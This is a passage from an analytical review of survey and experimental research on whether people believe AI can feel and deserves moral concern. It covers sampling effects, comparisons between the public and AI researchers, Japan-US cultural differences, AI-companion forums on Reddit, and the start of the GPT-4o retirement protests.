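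Belief that sentient AI already exists did not grow between 2023 and 2024, although chatbots improved a good deal in that time. In 2023, 19% of participants said sentient AI existed and 39% were unsure. In 2024, the figures were 17% and 38%.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the obvious explanation for the differences between the first two waves, but it changed several things at once: millions of people tried a chatbot, journalists wrote more about AI and its dangers, and friends had a new subject to argue about. The phrase "current AIs" also referred to more capable systems in 2023 than in 2021, so participants could reasonably have rated their analytical thinking higher without anyone influencing them. Because each wave sampled different people, the results cannot show whether any one person changed their mind. Pauketat mentions another wave in 2025, but the 2024 figures cannot show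 how people have reacted to chatbots released since then.

### How much depends on who is asked

Many researchers who study attitudes toward AI recruit participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. In 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the AIMS survey to 1,510 Prolific users as well as to their usual national sample. They chose Prolific's "representative sample" option, but the answers still differed significantly on 82% of the questions:

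| | National sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs already exist | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AIs do not exist | 45% | 64% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Have talked about robots or AI with a friend or relative | 34% | 59% |

The nine-point difference in support for a ban is larger than the change over three years. Comparing the 2021 national sample (58%) with the 2024 Prolific sample (57%) would suggest that opinion had not changed.

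Prolific users were more educated, more liberal and less religious than the national sample, and they expressed less moral concern for AI. Pauketat and colleagues estimated that the demographic characteristics and experiences they had measured explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so it would be hard to correct Prolific results by adjusting for age or education. An experiment on Prolific can still compare two randomly assigned groups fairly, but its average ratings may not match those of the country.

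In the data, people with more exposure to AI tended to express more moral concern for it. But the Prolific sample had much more exposure and expressed less concern. Some unmeasured difference between the samples must have outweighed any effect of exposure, so it would be rash to predict that the public will become more sympathetic as it uses AI more.

The last row of the table shows that at the end of 2024, only a third of the national sample said they had ever talked about robots or AI with a friend or relative. If they remembered correctly, most Americans had not formed their views in such conversations. Most had not formed them by talking to a machine either. Much of what they thought probably came from news, films and general ideas about what machines are. These all come from other people, though not from people they know.

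### Does using a chatbot go with believing in it?

In *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults about ChatGPT's capacity for experience. Of these, 67% saw at least some possibility that it has this capacity, and people who used ChatGPT more tended to attribute more experience to it.

This correlation could arise without use having any effect. Suppose that 20% of people start out believing that a chatbot can feel. Half of these believers go on to use it daily, perhaps because they enjoy its company, but only a quarter of the sceptics do. Nobody changes their mind. Among daily users, the proportion of believers will be

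(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 0.10 / 0.30 = 33%

and among everyone else it will be

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.75) = 0.10 / 0.70 = 14%

A survey would find belief more than twice as common among daily users, entirely because of who chose to use the chatbot.

Peers could also produce the correlation between use and belief. Someone whose colleagues are enthusiastic about ChatGPT is more likely to use it and to hear that there is "something going on in there". If colleagues influence both use and belief, the two will be correlated even if talking to ChatGPT doesn't change what people believe.

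Using a chatbot probably has some effect on beliefs, since beliefs diverged in the trial that randomly assigned people to a month with a warm or a cold chatbot. But that trial compared kinds of chatbot, while Colombatto and Fleming compared amounts of use. To find out whether use or belief came first outside a trial, researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly. If heavy and light users started with the same beliefs and later diverged, use would be a more plausible cause, although their friends' influence could still explain the result. A better test would be a company that gives a chatbot to half its offices for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of AI.

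In the first AIMS wave, owning an AI or robotic device did not predict moral consideration, but greater exposure to "narratives" about AI, such as news and science fiction, predicted five of six measures of it. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that stories and information may shape opinion more than owning a device does. However, their exposure score seems to be the average of two questions, which asked how often people read or watch material on AI and how often they interact with it. A high score could therefore come from watching films or from talking to a voice assistant every day. The result shows that ownership is a poor measure of contact with AI, but it does not show that stories matter more than use.

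### Traits, groups and perceived norms

People's attitudes might also differ because of their personalities or the groups they belong to. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) tested many possible predictors in an online survey of 300 US adults. The strongest were substratism (prejudice against AIs because they are not made of biological material), identifying as a science-fiction fan, believing that technological objects can have a spirit, and feeling positive emotions towards AIs.

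Two of these predictors, substratism and positive emotions, come close to restating the moral consideration they are supposed to predict. In the AIMS survey, one statement used to measure substratism is "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans." Anyone who agrees with that has already answered much of the question about moral consideration. The positive emotions included compassion and respect, which overlap with moral consideration in the same way, so neither predictor explains where an attitude came from.

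Identifying as a science-fiction fan is more informative because it means belonging to a group. Fans discuss stories in which androids suffer and rebel, so a new fan could learn from the others to take artificial minds seriously. But people may also become fans because they already sympathize with androids, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Belief in technological spirits could likewise come from a religious upbringing, fiction, or a person's own inclination to see life in things.

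Social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups dominating others, looks more like a stable trait, as does openness to experience. Pauketat and Anthis expected people who favour hierarchy to give AIs less moral consideration and open-minded people to give them more, but neither trait was among the strongest predictors. The general tendency to anthropomorphise was not among them either, and in the first AIMS wave it was also a weaker and less consistent predictor than belief in spirits. Stable traits change slowly, but they are not necessarily inborn and can owe a good deal to upbringing.

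The study also measured how much participants thought people value humans over nonhumans, a perceived social norm. If attitudes towards AI closely followed such norms, this should have been a strong predictor, but it was not among the top four either. However, the norm was about nonhumans in general, and someone may know that most people value humans above pigs without knowing what most people think about chatbots.

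The first AIMS wave included a statement more directly relevant to peer influence: "Most people who are important to me think that robots/AIs cannot have feelings." If people adopt the views of those around them, those who agree with this statement should show less concern for AIs, but they showed more. Pauketat and colleagues call the result ambiguous and point out that a single question is an unreliable measure. Perhaps people who care about AIs have argued about them with their families and learned that they are in the minority, while people who don't care have never asked. The result doesn't support the idea that people simply copy their friends, but it is too weak to refute it.

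Political differences are somewhat clearer. Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,061 US adults and found that liberals were more likely than conservatives to favour legal protection and personhood for sentient AI. The AIMS data from 2024 point the same way, and allow a rough estimate of the size of the difference. The Prolific sample was 0.31 points more liberal on a five-point scale. From the analysis of the gap between the samples, that difference should have raised its score on the treatment of sentient AIs by about 27% of 0.19 points, which gives

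0.27 × 0.19 / 0.31 ≈ 0.16

points for each step towards the liberal end. Very liberal and very conservative people would then differ by about two-thirds of a point on a scale from 1 to 7, if everything else about them were the same. Politics made almost no difference to ratings of concern for particular kinds of AI, such as personal assistants. Perhaps statements about rights and respect remind people of political arguments about other groups, while a question about a voice assistant does not.

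The same analysis suggests that younger people were slightly more sympathetic, but it includes no separate figure for religion. Prolific users were less religious and less concerned about AI than the national sample. The two samples also differed in many other ways, so this is very weak evidence about the effect of religion.

### AI researchers and the public

If attitudes depended mainly on technical knowledge, people who build AI systems should see them very differently from everyone else. Colombatto and Fleming concluded that ordinary intuitions about AI consciousness can differ from those of experts. One possibility is that the public is credulous and the profession sceptical.

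Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, put the same questions to both groups in May 2024. They surveyed 825 US adults through Prolific and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2022. They told participants that subjective experience meant having a point of view of one's own, from which to see, hear or feel pleasure and pain. Some participants gave the probability that an AI system with such experience would exist by certain dates, and all of them gave the probability that none ever would. The medians were:

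| Probability that an AI system has subjective experience | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Members of the public were a little more likely to think that such an AI already existed, but also more likely to think that one never would. Other participants gave the year by which they thought the probability would reach 50%, and the median was 2050 in both groups. Combining the two kinds of forecast showed no significant difference in timing between the groups.

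Disagreement within each group was much larger than the difference between the groups. For 2024, the average probabilities were 12.5% among AI researchers and 16.3% among the public, a gap of 3.8 points, or about a sixth of the standard deviation in either group. At least half of the researchers gave 1% or less, so the rest must have averaged around 24%. Even people who design neural networks and know how they work evidently disagree on the question.

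The true gap may be wider than this because the public sample came from Prolific. Later that year, a smaller share of Prolific users than of the national AIMS sample believed that sentient AI already existed. Prolific users also resemble AI researchers in having more experience with AI. The researchers who responded may not have been typical either, since only 6.2% of those who received the invitation replied. But the email did not mention that the survey was about subjective experience, which makes it less likely that people with strong views on the subject were overrepresented.

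AI researchers are also not necessarily experts on consciousness. Most of them study how to make systems perform tasks, while philosophers and neuroscientists study what experience is and how to detect it. The survey therefore compares the public with experts on AI rather than experts on consciousness.

The two groups differed more about whether AI would need subjective experience to do certain jobs. Most of the public thought that an AI could not work at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books without it. For every task on the list, most AI researchers disagreed. This difference could matter as chatbots take on more such work. A person who is convinced that good therapy requires feeling, and who gets what seems like good therapy from a chatbot, has a reason to conclude that the chatbot feels. A researcher who thinks therapy doesn't require feeling would not have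 that reason after the same conversation.

The public and AI researchers also differed about policy. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17% of researchers. The public was also more likely to support immediate government regulation (66%, compared with 41% of researchers). AI researchers have careers and funding at stake and work with colleagues who do too, so their profession may influence their views on policy as much as their knowledge does. The survey can't separate these two influences or show whether researchers held the same views before they entered the field.

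Dreksler and colleagues also asked participants to guess what others typically forecast. Both groups tended to guess that people expected conscious AI sooner than they actually did, though each was accurate about its own members when asked for a year rather than a probability. If people adjust their views towards what they think others believe, these mistakes could spread an expectation that few people held at first. News coverage might cause the mistakes, because a claim that conscious AI is imminent makes a better story than an expression of uncertainty.

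### What changes when the question changes

Several very different figures have already appeared for how many Americans think that AI can feel. They come from different questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Are any existing robots or AIs sentient? (AIMS, 2023) | 19% yes, 39% not sure |
| Is ChatGPT sentient? (AIMS supplement, 2023) | 10% yes |
| Could ChatGPT have experiences? (Colombatto and Fleming) | 67% gave some possibility |
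| How likely is it that an AI has subjective experience now? (Dreksler and colleagues, 2024) | Median of 5% |

These results look contradictory but could all describe the same public. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 33 might put the chance that some AI can feel at zero, 30 at 5%, 20 at 20% and 17 at 60%. Then 67 of them give it some chance, and the median estimate is 5%. If people say "yes" only when they think something is more likely than not, 17 will say that sentient AI exists. The average estimate is about 16%, the same as Dreksler and colleagues found. A journalist could accurately report either that two-thirds of these people think AI might be conscious or that fewer than one in five think it is, and the two reports would give readers opposite impressions.

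A question about ChatGPT is also narrower than one about any AI. Somebody might suspect that a company has a sentient machine in its laboratory and still think that ChatGPT is only a program. Dreksler and colleagues note that people may also be more sceptical when a question's definition emphasises pleasure and pain than when it covers experience in general, which can include merely seeing or hearing.

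Adding the word "sentient" has an even clearer effect on moral questions. In 2023, the AIMS researchers asked one national sample about sentient AIs and another about AIs in general:

| Statement | Agreed, about all AIs | Agreed, about sentient AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing them is wrong | 61% | 76% |
| They deserve to be treated with respect | 56% | 71% |
| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | 46% | 65% |
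| I support campaigns against their exploitation | 53% | 56% |

The right-hand column shows what people think would follow if a machine could feel. Because a sentient AI can suffer by definition, the column leaves out whether an AI can suffer at all, which is the question people disagree about most. Quoting it as evidence of concern for today's chatbots would considerably exaggerate that concern.

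The figures in the left-hand column are still surprisingly high, given how few people say that any AI is sentient. Some participants may have been thinking of the owner's property, or of what torturing a robot would reveal about the torturer. The word "torture" may also have raised the figures, since it suggests a victim that can suffer, and people seldom want to endorse it. All four statements also favour kindness, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would inflate the results.

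Survey results also depend on how people without an opinion are counted. The 75% who supported respect for sentient AIs in 2021 were 75% of those who expressed a view, not of everyone asked. On average, 17% of respondents chose "no opinion" on statements of this kind. If the same share did so on this statement, about 62% of all respondents supported it.

Pauketat and Anthis found that people attributed more capacity for emotion to future AIs than to current ones, so answers also depend on the period in question. When participants are asked about "robots and AIs" without a date, each has to decide whether to think of a robot vacuum cleaner or an android from a film.

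More people support treating AIs kindly than giving them rights. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 38% supported giving them legal rights. Similarly, 68% agreed that if a language model became able to suffer, people must not cause it unnecessary suffering, but only 50% agreed that people must respect its personhood. This fits the earlier finding by Lima and colleagues that support for protecting robots from cruelty fell when the statement called that protection a right.

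The word "rights" can also cover different things. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports a September 2025 poll of 353 adults who used AI for mental health. In the poll, 38% favoured limited rights for very advanced AIs, 8% favoured rights similar to those of humans, 34% wanted no legal rights and 20% were unsure. The margin of error was 6.8 points, so the poll does not show whether limited rights or no rights had more support. The description of limited rights included obligations as well as protections, so participants could have chosen that option because they wanted an AI to be answerable for bad advice, without caring about its welfare. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, strong majorities of both groups thought that AI systems with subjective experience should be held accountable for their actions, but far fewer wanted them to have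 civil or political rights.

It also matters whether a question is about what the law is or what it should be. Martínez and Winter cite a survey of more than 500 US law professors, of whom just over 6% regarded some artificially intelligent beings as persons under the law. In their own survey, about a third of ordinary adults thought sentient AI should have personhood in at least some cases. The professors may have been less sympathetic than the public, or they may have answered from their knowledge of current law.

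## Comparisons between cultures

Nearly everyone in those surveys lived in the United States. Americans share the same national news and grew up with many of the same films about killer robots, so surveying only Americans cannot show how that news and those films affect attitudes toward AI. A broader test is to compare how people raised in different societies treat the same machine. Researchers usually choose Japan because it has many robots and a reputation for being fond of them.

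### Sharing money with a machine

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared how people in Japan and the United States treated an AI agent when money was at stake. The researchers recruited 600 people in Japan through a crowd-work website in the summer of 2021, and compared their choices with those of 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. Each person played one game once, either with another participant or with the AI. The researchers said the AI was being developed to care about the results of its decisions much as people do, but it actually cooperated at random, as often as human players in the same role had.

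In the Trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between giving both players 70 points and taking 100 points while the first player gets none. In Japan a point was worth ¥2, so the selfish choice earned the second player an extra ¥60, or about 60 US cents at the rate the researchers used.

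In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Two players who cooperate do better than two who don't, but each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Someone who cooperates with a selfish partner gets nothing, whereas two selfish players get 30 points each. These are the percentages who cooperated:

| | Japan, with a human | Japan, with the AI | US, with a human | US, with the AI |
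|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The second players' choices are the most informative because these players already knew that their partner had trusted them, so they could not claim to be protecting themselves. Americans returned that trust less than half as often when their partner was an AI as when it was a human. In Japan the gap was only ten percentage points, which could be due to chance.

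Afterwards, players rated their emotions from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited the AI in either game, guilt averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the US. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5, while Japanese players felt about equally guilty whether they had exploited a human or the AI. Guilt may have kept some Japanese players from exploiting the AI, but the researchers could not test this because they measured guilt only after the game and did not vary it.

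Karpus and colleagues found evidence that Japanese players exploited the AI less than Americans did, at least in the Trust game. The Prisoner's Dilemma results pointed the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also write that the exploitation of machines is "absent in Japan", but their evidence is too weak to support that claim. By their own calculation, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed in Japan.

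Someone can also share money with a machine without believing that it has moral standing. The AI's points benefited no one, but Karpus and colleagues suggest that Japanese players may have been more inclined to imagine a person behind the AI, or more concerned about their own reputation.

### Chatbots as company

In *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (2025), Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine asked people how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a friend or a stranger. Their first study surveyed 419 students of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent at a Canadian university. Both groups preferred a friend to a chatbot, but the gap was 2.85 standard deviations among students of European descent and 1.60 among those of East Asian descent.

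The second study included 984 adults (360 in the US, 314 in China and 310 in Japan). Americans expected to enjoy talking to a stranger more than to a chatbot, while Chinese participants expected the opposite. Participants also read a conversation that left one person feeling that a lasting friendship was possible, and learned that the other party was either a chatbot or a human. Americans approved less if it was a chatbot. Chinese participants approved about equally in both cases, but Japanese participants did not differ reliably from Americans. Grouping the Chinese and Japanese participants together as "East Asians" would have hidden this pattern.

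Folk and colleagues recruited the Americans through Prolific and the other two groups through Qualtrics, a survey company. Prolific users had expressed less moral concern for AI than other Americans in the AIMS survey, so part of the gap could come from how participants were recruited. Nobody in either study talked to a chatbot, and people can expect to enjoy a chatbot's company without thinking it can be wronged.

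### One survey in many countries

The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people in more than 70 countries, asked directly about consciousness and reports that 36.3% of participants had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. These experiences differ, since a user may feel understood by a program they are sure is not conscious. The organisation's *How the World Lives with AI* states that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious. If that figure comes from the same question, it overstates what participants said.

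In Arabic-speaking regions, 93 to 100% of respondents agreed with a statement that described AI as a "well-oiled machine" and denied that it was conscious, compared with 19 to 22% in Southern Europe. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that scepticism is often a shared cultural norm, while belief tends to come from personal experience. But near-unanimity does not show that people are following a norm, because they may have reached the same conclusion separately, or the statement may have had a different meaning in translation.

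These percentages may also rest on small samples. Earth Species Project's *What the World Thinks About AI and Animal Communication* (2025) describes a round of the survey on another subject, with 1,057 people in 67 countries, an average of 16 per country. With 16 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 25 points either way. Combining countries into regions reduces the error, and chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap of 78 points, even between groups of 20. But chance could easily exaggerate a gap, especially since the organisation was reporting the widest one it had found.

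### Whether Japan is really different

Several studies find no difference between Japan and other countries in attitudes toward robots, or find the Japanese less positive, contrary to expectation. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) review research in which Japanese participants worried more than Americans and the Dutch about robots' effect on society, and accepted and trusted robots less than Germans did. Other studies they review found the Japanese more positive than the British or the Koreans.

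Two experiments, with 320 Dutch and Japanese adults in all, did little to settle whether the two cultures differ in their attitudes to robots. On a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots, the Dutch were more negative than the Japanese about robots and emotions only in the first experiment, and about interacting with robots only in the second.

Diana and colleagues also used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words that share a key. Someone who is faster when "robot" shares a key with "bad" than with "good" presumably associates robots with bad things. People in both countries slightly favoured humans over robots, and the countries did not differ reliably. In a 2009 study by Karl MacDorman and colleagues, which the review describes, Japanese participants reported warmer feelings towards robots than Americans did, but the two groups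 also had similar test scores. The Japanese participants may have been giving the answer they thought was expected of them. However, the test measures associations rather than moral concern, so a person could show a bias against robots and still object to someone kicking one.

Moral judgments about robots can also be similar across cultures, even when beliefs about what robots feel differ. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021), Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found parallel patterns of blame in the US and Japan when robots faced dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. According to Karpus and colleagues, the same study found that the Japanese were more likely to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain.

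Some apparent differences may only reflect how people use rating scales. Suppose a Canadian and a Japanese person both feel that a friend's company is worth 6 out of 7 and a chatbot's is worth 2. The Canadian writes 6 and 2. The Japanese person avoids extreme answers, so moves both halfway towards the middle and writes 5 and 3. The gap shrinks from four points to two, so the Japanese person seems to like chatbots more, although their opinions are identical. This could explain part of the result among the Canadian students, whose two groups differed in the size of the gap. It cannot explain why the Chinese participants preferred a chatbot to a stranger, because moving answers towards the middle does not change their order.

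The same habit of choosing middle answers might explain why guilt averaged 2.5 in Japan, near the middle of the scale, and 0.7 in the US. Karpus and colleagues checked this among players who had cooperated with each other and found that the Japanese reported extreme emotions as readily as the Americans did. The choices in the game are even better evidence, since players were deciding how to divide money.

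Even when people answer a survey question carefully, those in different countries may understand it differently, so the same answer may not mean the same thing. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, surveyed 313 people from South Korea, Japan, Germany and the US. Among the Germans and Americans, those who believed more strongly in spirits in nature tended to place a robot closer to humans. Among the Koreans and Japanese, stronger believers tended instead to explain the robot's behaviour in terms of mental states. Spatola and colleagues suggest that Westerners may take "Does this robot have a mind?" to mean "Is it like a human?", while East Asians may take it to mean "Can it think and have emotions?"

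### Spirits in objects

The most common explanation for Japanese attitudes to robots is animism, the belief that objects and natural things have a spirit or share in life. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* quotes the writer Gal, who traces these attitudes to the Shinto belief that spirits can dwell in objects and the Buddhist belief that inanimate things have the character of the Buddha. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises an essay in which Naho Kitano makes a similar case and adds that the Japanese assume designers will make robots that respect society's values. By contrast, the book of Genesis says that God made humans in his own image and gave them dominion over other creatures.

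Shinto can affect people's attitudes toward artificial minds even if they aren't devout. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) describes Shinto as more a matter of practice than creed, and for many people as closer to a national identity. A survey that asked only about religious belief could therefore miss its influence.

If the explanation is right, more animistic people within Japan should also care more about robots. *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,802 adults in the US and 1,979 in Japan. Participants rated how acceptable it was to mistreat humanoid robots in 13 scenes, such as someone repeatedly firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods. The Japanese participants disapproved more, by 0.54 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Japanese participant would disapprove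 more than a randomly chosen American about 65% of the time.

Ikari and colleagues found that people in Japan with stronger animistic beliefs showed more moral concern for robots. In the US, people who put humans at the centre of the world showed less. Being more religious was associated with more concern in Japan but less in the US, which is good evidence that religion has no single effect on attitudes to robots. But the researchers combined their animism questions with a questionnaire about anthropomorphism, so the animism result may partly mean that people who see human qualities in things also see them in robots.

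It is also doubtful that animism differs enough between countries to explain the whole gap. From the figures that Spatola and colleagues report, East Asians scored only about 0.24 standard deviations higher on animism than Westerners. Suppose that each standard deviation of animism raises moral concern by half a standard deviation, which would be a strong effect. Animism would then account for

0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12

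standard deviations of the 0.54 that separated Japan from the US, or less than a quarter. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies measured animism differently and only 54 of Spatola's participants were Japanese.

Other results fit the explanation poorly. The students of East Asian and European descent in Canada differed in their attitudes to chatbots but not in animism. Karpus and colleagues cite a study in which people in China, which also has a long Buddhist tradition, found it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles than human-driven ones. The widest gap the Collective Intelligence Project found was between Arabic-speaking regions, where the main religion is Islam, and Southern Europe, where it is Christianity. Scholars do not usually regard either religion as animistic.

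### Exposure, media and government

*Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) considers history and exposure to robots as well as religion. Robots are more common in Japan, and familiarity might make people more comfortable with them. But researchers have also used familiarity to explain why some Japanese samples were more negative, arguing that these participants knew robots' limitations. Exposure could plausibly have either effect, so it explains little until someone specifies when to expect each one.

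Folk and colleagues asked participants how much advanced technology they encountered in daily life. Japanese participants reported no more than Americans did, so exposure is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups, although a single question is a crude measure. How readily people anthropomorphised technology statistically explained part of the gap. This does not show why Japanese participants anthropomorphised more, and liking chatbots may lead people to see them as more human.

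Popular culture may also help explain the differences. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) points out that Japanese people may associate robots with Astro Boy, a beloved manga character, while many Western films are about machines that turn on their makers. The Japanese government has also promoted social robots. According to the January 2021 report on AI ethics, a Cabinet Office council called for a living environment based on AI but warned against depending on it too much.

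Families may not want robots at home even where films and official plans are enthusiastic about them. *Global AI Ethics* cites ethnographers who found that most Japanese families were rather unwilling to use robots to care for elderly relatives. Šabanović (2014) also questions the idea, repeated by writers since at least the 1980s, that the Japanese are uniquely accepting of robots. That reputation could itself influence attitudes if people in Japan who hear that the Japanese love robots come to see loving robots as part of being Japanese.

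Most of these alternatives to animism still involve social influence. Children learn religious customs from their families, and companies and governments decide which robots and stories they grow up with. Only one of the explanations, a habit of avoiding extreme answers, would mean that the attitudes themselves do not differ.

### Migrants and differences within a country

A study comparing Japan with the United States has a sample of only two societies, however many people take part. The countries differ in religion, language, economics and much else, and any of these could explain a difference in attitudes. Goethe-Institut's *Culture shock in the robot age*, written by a co-author of a review of 50 studies, says that researchers cannot conclude that Japanese culture in itself caused the country's acceptance of robots. Adding countries would help if researchers included some where the explanations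 predict different attitudes, such as an animistic society with few robots.

People who move between countries offer another test. Among the Canadian students of East Asian descent, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot slightly more (0.25 standard deviations) than those born there. Growing up in Canada may have made the Canadian-born students less favourable. But some of the students born abroad may have come from other Western countries, and families who emigrated a generation ago may differ from recent emigrants.

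Siblings would make a fairer comparison. If a family moves from Osaka to Toronto when one child is 4 and the other is 14, the children share parents and a religious background but spend different parts of their childhood in each country. If the younger children in many such families grew up with more Canadian views of robots, researchers would still need to compare these sibling pairs with pairs in families that stayed in Japan, to allow for age and birth order. If the gap between siblings was wider in the families that moved, friends, schools and media in the new country would be a likely cause.

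Comparing groups within a country can separate causes that are hard to tell apart when comparing countries. Japanese Christians and Japanese Buddhists see many of the same robots and television programmes, so comparing them would better show what religion contributes. Researchers could study exposure if a government with too few care robots for every nursing home allocated them by lottery. A year later, they could ask residents and their families whether anyone can wrong a robot, and compare answers from homes that received robots with answers from homes that did not.

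## Online communities, companies and lawmakers

An online forum can develop its own customs within months, while religions and schools take generations to shape attitudes across a country. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people who love their chatbots and people who despise robots have each found like-minded people online. Companies and legislators have also started to say publicly whether anyone should care about AI for its own sake. Most of this is written and dated, so it is easy to study. But because people choose which forums to join, it is much harder to tell whether what they read there changed their minds.

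### A forum for people with AI partners

Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, examined 1,506 of the highest-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum that began in December 2024 and gained more than 27,000 members in under a year. They used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify the posts. Its classifications matched a second model's only moderately, so the percentages are rough. Some members wear wedding rings or have held a ceremony with their chatbot. Most of these partners are general-purpose chatbots rather than specialised companion apps. A relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system was mentioned in 36.7% of posts, and one with Replika in only 1.6%.

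It is hard to tell how many members think their partner can feel, because the moderators ban discussion of AI sentience, which they say "tends to derail what the community is about". One member wrote, "I know she's 'just' code", but also professed love for her and worried about forcing her into a relationship. This looks like moral concern without much belief in a mind. But members who think their companion is conscious have good reason to keep quiet, given the ban and the risk of ridicule from outsiders. The ban also applies to sceptics, so newcomers will seldom see anyone argue either side.

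Members teach newcomers how to manage a chatbot. About 5% of the posts offered guidance on using ChatGPT. Experienced members recommend telling the chatbot when it sounds generic and praising it when it sounds like itself. They also suggest saving a description of its style, which one member calls its "voice DNA", and pasting this into the settings whenever its personality drifts. Another member has a chatbot companion pick random numbers for its own mood, health and hunger, so that it behaves differently from day to day.

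The forum's advice changes how the machine behaves. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who spent a month with a warmer chatbot became more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. A newcomer who follows the forum's advice will probably also end up with a warmer and more consistent companion, and may then honestly report that personal experience convinced them, not anyone's opinion. A study that treated peers and the machine's behaviour as separate causes would wrongly attribute the newcomer's belief to the machine alone.

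Of the 1,506 posts, 28.5% sought validation, 18.6% offered support and 11.4% argued for wider acceptance of AI relationships, but only 1.9% warned others about risks. Pataranutaporn and colleagues could collect only top-ranked posts, so these figures reflect what members approve of more than what they usually write. Warnings might be common but get few votes.

New members tend to introduce their partners in similar ways, giving a name, a personality and an account of how the relationship began by accident. In 61% of the posts that explained how someone came to have an AI companion, the writer described it as unplanned. These accounts could well be true, since many people first use ChatGPT for work. But an unplanned romance also makes the writer seem less desperate, and most newcomers have read the forum for some time before they post, so they know which stories other members welcome. Any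 change in their beliefs may have happened before they posted, when researchers who study posts cannot see it.

In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used several AI models to classify 5,504 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI companions. Although the search favoured words about relationships and attachment, only 45% of the posts concerned the user's relationship with their own bot. Of the posts about bots in general, 85% contained no emotional language, compared with 33% of posts about the user's own bot. People can evidently be devoted to one chatbot and discuss others as products, so affection in these forums does not imply concern for AI in general.

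### Ridicule from outside

Many members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI hide their relationships from family and friends. One wrote that it hurt to feel closest to someone who was "not acceptable to the world around me". Their caution is reasonable, since only 17% of people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey found AI romantic partners acceptable, although 54% found AI companions acceptable for lonely people.

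One member complained that harassment was making people leave the forum and similar groups, but hostile posts also brought people in. Some of those who said how they had found the forum had followed a link from another Reddit community, often in a post mocking the forum. One had arrived through "a hateful post" and was relieved to find other people in the same position.

Ridicule may therefore lead sympathetic people to gather in one place and stay silent everywhere else. Their colleagues and relatives then rarely hear anyone defend AI relationships, and may conclude that everyone they know disapproves. That impression could discourage others from speaking up, even if many of them privately have no objection.

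### How selection imitates influence

A forum can be full of believers without having persuaded anyone. Suppose that 200 people out of 1,000 believe chatbots can feel. Of these believers, 10% join a forum about AI companions, compared with 1% of the other 800. The forum will have

200 × 0.10 = 20 believers

800 × 0.01 = 8 others

and the proportion of believers will be

20 / (20 + 8) = 71%

even though the proportion in the whole population is 20% and nobody has changed their mind. A visitor who read the forum and then talked to the neighbours might easily conclude that the forum had converted its members.

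Selection continues after people join. If half of the eight members who aren't believers get bored and leave, the share of believers rises to 20 out of 24, or 83%. Surveys of the forum before and after they left would show belief rising by 12 percentage points, as if members had convinced one another. Surveying the same people both times, including those who had left, would show that no one had changed their mind.

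*Technically Love* (2026) follows the stories people tell about AI romance over time and across a wider range of Reddit communities. This gives a fuller picture than one forum can, but any change in the stories may reflect a change in who is posting. An experiment could deal better with this selection problem. Reddit could recommend a companion forum to a random half of users who had never visited one, then survey both halves privately some months later. Few people would follow the recommendation, so the study would need a very large sample, but any reliable difference between the halves would be due to the recommendation.

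Forums may still influence their members. People who arrive with a vague fondness for a chatbot may leave with words for that feeling and a belief that thousands of others share it. The calculation shows only that the forum's composition is poor evidence of such influence.

### Protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored it as an option for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

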